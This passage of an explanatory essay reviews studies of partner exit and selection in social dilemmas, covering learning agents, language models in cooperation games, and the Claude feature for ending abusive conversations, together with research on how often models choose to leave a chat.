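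Leung and Turrini (2024) tested exit in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. They used the payoffs of the running example with 20 agents, who played 20 rounds per episode. Before each new round, either partner could leave, and both then got a random partner from the pool. The agents learned to defect during the first 500 episodes and changed partners most of the time. Two rules for leaving then spread. Some agents stayed with cooperators and left defectors, a rule now usually called Out-for-Tat, while others stayed with anyone. Cooperation overtook defection after about 20,000 episodes and levelled off at around 85%.

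Leung and Turrini think agents learned to leave defectors quickly because they lost nothing by leaving, whereas retaliation can also hurt the agent that retaliates. Late in training, the few agents that still always defected made most of the decisions to leave. When the researchers forced every agent to follow Out-for-Tat, cooperation grew faster but ended at a similar level.

Each agent saw a new partner's last move, so the two weren't complete strangers. Suppose half the partners in the pool play tit-for-tat and half always cooperate. A hit-and-run agent scores 1 against the first half, who can see that it has just defected, and 5 against the second. It averages 3, the same as an agent in a steady cooperative partnership, so it does worse than that agent once more than half the pool plays tit-for-tat. The agents also couldn't tell which round they were in, so they couldn't learn to cheat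 in the last one.

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed information about a new partner's past. Their agents learned to stay with a new partner at first, whatever it did, and to leave defectors only in later rounds. Couples in the trust-building phase also stay together through early defection.

When agents choose among many possible partners, they need to know more. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues returned to the set-up in which an agent picks a partner who can't refuse, but let each agent remember only what others had last done to it. Both partners cooperated in fewer than 20% of encounters, or in just over 40% when both used each encounter to learn whom to pick. When one randomly chosen agent also watched each game and remembered what it saw, mutual cooperation rose above 90% in a group of 30 agents.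 A single witness was enough because the agents couldn't change their names, which a cheat could otherwise have done easily to make the witness's memory useless.

### Why it helps if agents differ

In these experiments agents could retaliate as well as choose or leave partners, so it is hard to tell how much leaving contributed. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, use a mathematical model to isolate the effect of leaving. Each agent is equally likely to cooperate with any partner and changes that probability only between episodes, so it can't retaliate during one. The researchers also set the rule for when agents leave, so the model shows how leaving affects learning agents but not whether they would choose to leave.

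Suppose that cooperating costs an agent *e* and gives its partner *b*, that an episode has two rounds, and that partners stay together only if both cooperated. An agent that cooperates in both rounds pays 2*e*. In return, it may keep a partner who has just cooperated and is therefore more likely than a stranger to cooperate again. The net gain from cooperating is

*b* × (variance) − 2*e*,

where the variance measures how much agents differ in their chances of cooperating.

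For example, if half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, an agent that cooperates in the first round will have a second-round partner who cooperates 66% of the time on average. An agent that defects gets a stranger, who cooperates 50% of the time on average. The difference, 0.16, equals the variance in the agents' cooperation rates. In the paper's simulations *b* is 3 and *e* is 0.1, so the better partner adds 0.48 to an agent's payoff and cooperating subtracts 0.2. Agents therefore learn to cooperate more. If every agent cooperated half the time, a partner who had just cooperated would be no better than a stranger, and cooperation would decline.

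The condition is hard to meet. The variance can't exceed a quarter, so over two rounds *b* has to be more than eight times *e*. The paper mentions only the weaker requirement that *b* be more than four times *e*. In the example from Graser and colleagues, *b* was only three times *e*. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet, since a good partnership then lasts longer.

Agents that start out identical can still come to cooperate because different luck during learning makes them diverge. In the simulations, a higher learning rate made these differences large enough for a group of cooperators to form. The population then split into cooperators and defectors rather than becoming fully cooperative.

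The opposite rule, under which partners stay together only when both defect, works equally well over two rounds because a defector tends to stay with another defector. In the example, its partner in the second round cooperates only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a stranger. Retaliators in the simulations by Graser and colleagues trapped defectors in much the same way. If pairs always stay together or always part, everyone ends up defecting, because an agent's behaviour then has no effect on whom it plays next.

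### Language models choosing a group

Unlike learning agents, which start with no knowledge of cooperation, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are trained on a great deal of text about it, including text about the prisoner's dilemma. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let these models choose between two groups, but not leave a particular partner.

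In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each chose one of two groups and then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of only one group could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The researchers changed the names that agents saw every round, so no agent could follow or avoid a particular cheat.

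| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, as did o3-mini in its two other settings. The choice of group doesn't explain the difference, because o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting always chose the group with sanctions and still contributed less than GPT-4o-mini, which often chose the other group.

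The more cooperative models also rarely punished. Llama punished about 6 times for every 100 rewards, while people in the earlier experiment that this one was based on punished more often than they rewarded. So the models' cooperation can't have depended much on actually being punished, although the threat of punishment may still have mattered.

### Language models that can't leave

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. Two of its conditions show what happens at the extremes, when partners can't separate and when they can't stay together, but it did not test letting agents leave a partner or choose their group.

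The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each model to maximise its own points. They ran Gemini both with and without reasoning. The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in every combination of partners. Payoffs in the table are scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

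| Rules of play | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One game only | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner throughout | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, recent record visible | 0.32 | not tested |
| As above, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | not tested |
| A mediator plays for those who ask it to | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Binding payments that depend on what players do | 0.80 | 1.00 |

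In games played only once, nearly all the models defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This complicates Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning makes models less cooperative, although they hadn't told their agents what to aim for.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Both worked well but need someone to enforce them. Keeping the same partner needed no enforcement. It worked less well at first, but after selection it did almost as well as the others.

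When the models had a new partner in every round, they could see each other's records but made poor use of them. They usually defected against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. An agent therefore gained little from a good record. Showing the models more of the history made matters slightly worse.

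Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with enough future rounds, full cooperation is an equilibrium both with a fixed partner and with the fuller records. But the models behaved very differently in the two conditions, so it would be risky to predict from theory what they would do if they could leave.

Theory suggests that being able to leave could make things worse in this prisoner's dilemma, where each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Two players who can't part could cooperate from the start and score 1. If they could leave freely for partners who knew nothing about them, they would need two rounds of trust-building, according to the calculation for the society of strangers, and the best score with everyone following the same plan would be 0.64. But real models often meet a partner who defects, and then being able to leave might help them.

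### Ending a conversation

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its Claude models a limited form of exit by letting them end a conversation in its public chat app if a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic intended this as a last resort, after attempts to redirect the conversation had failed. The company said it was very unsure whether its models had any welfare to protect, and presented the feature as a precaution with little downside.

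In *The LLM Has Left the Chat* (2025), Danielle Ensign, Henry Sleight and Kyle Fish studied how often models left a conversation when given the option. They offered it in several ways, such as a tool the model could use or a direct question about whether it wanted to leave. The rate varied widely with the model and with how they presented the option. A high rate is therefore hard to read as a settled preference for leaving, since a small change in wording can produce a different answer.

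A user whose conversation ended under the August 2025 rules could open a new one immediately. In the terms used for Ben, the user's *V* and *W* were almost equal, because the next partner was the same model, which would help just as readily, and the ended conversation didn't count against the user. Someone who had opened the chat only to be abusive lost almost nothing. A user who had spent an afternoon explaining a project might lose some work, but could recover much of it by editing an earlier message and continuing from there.
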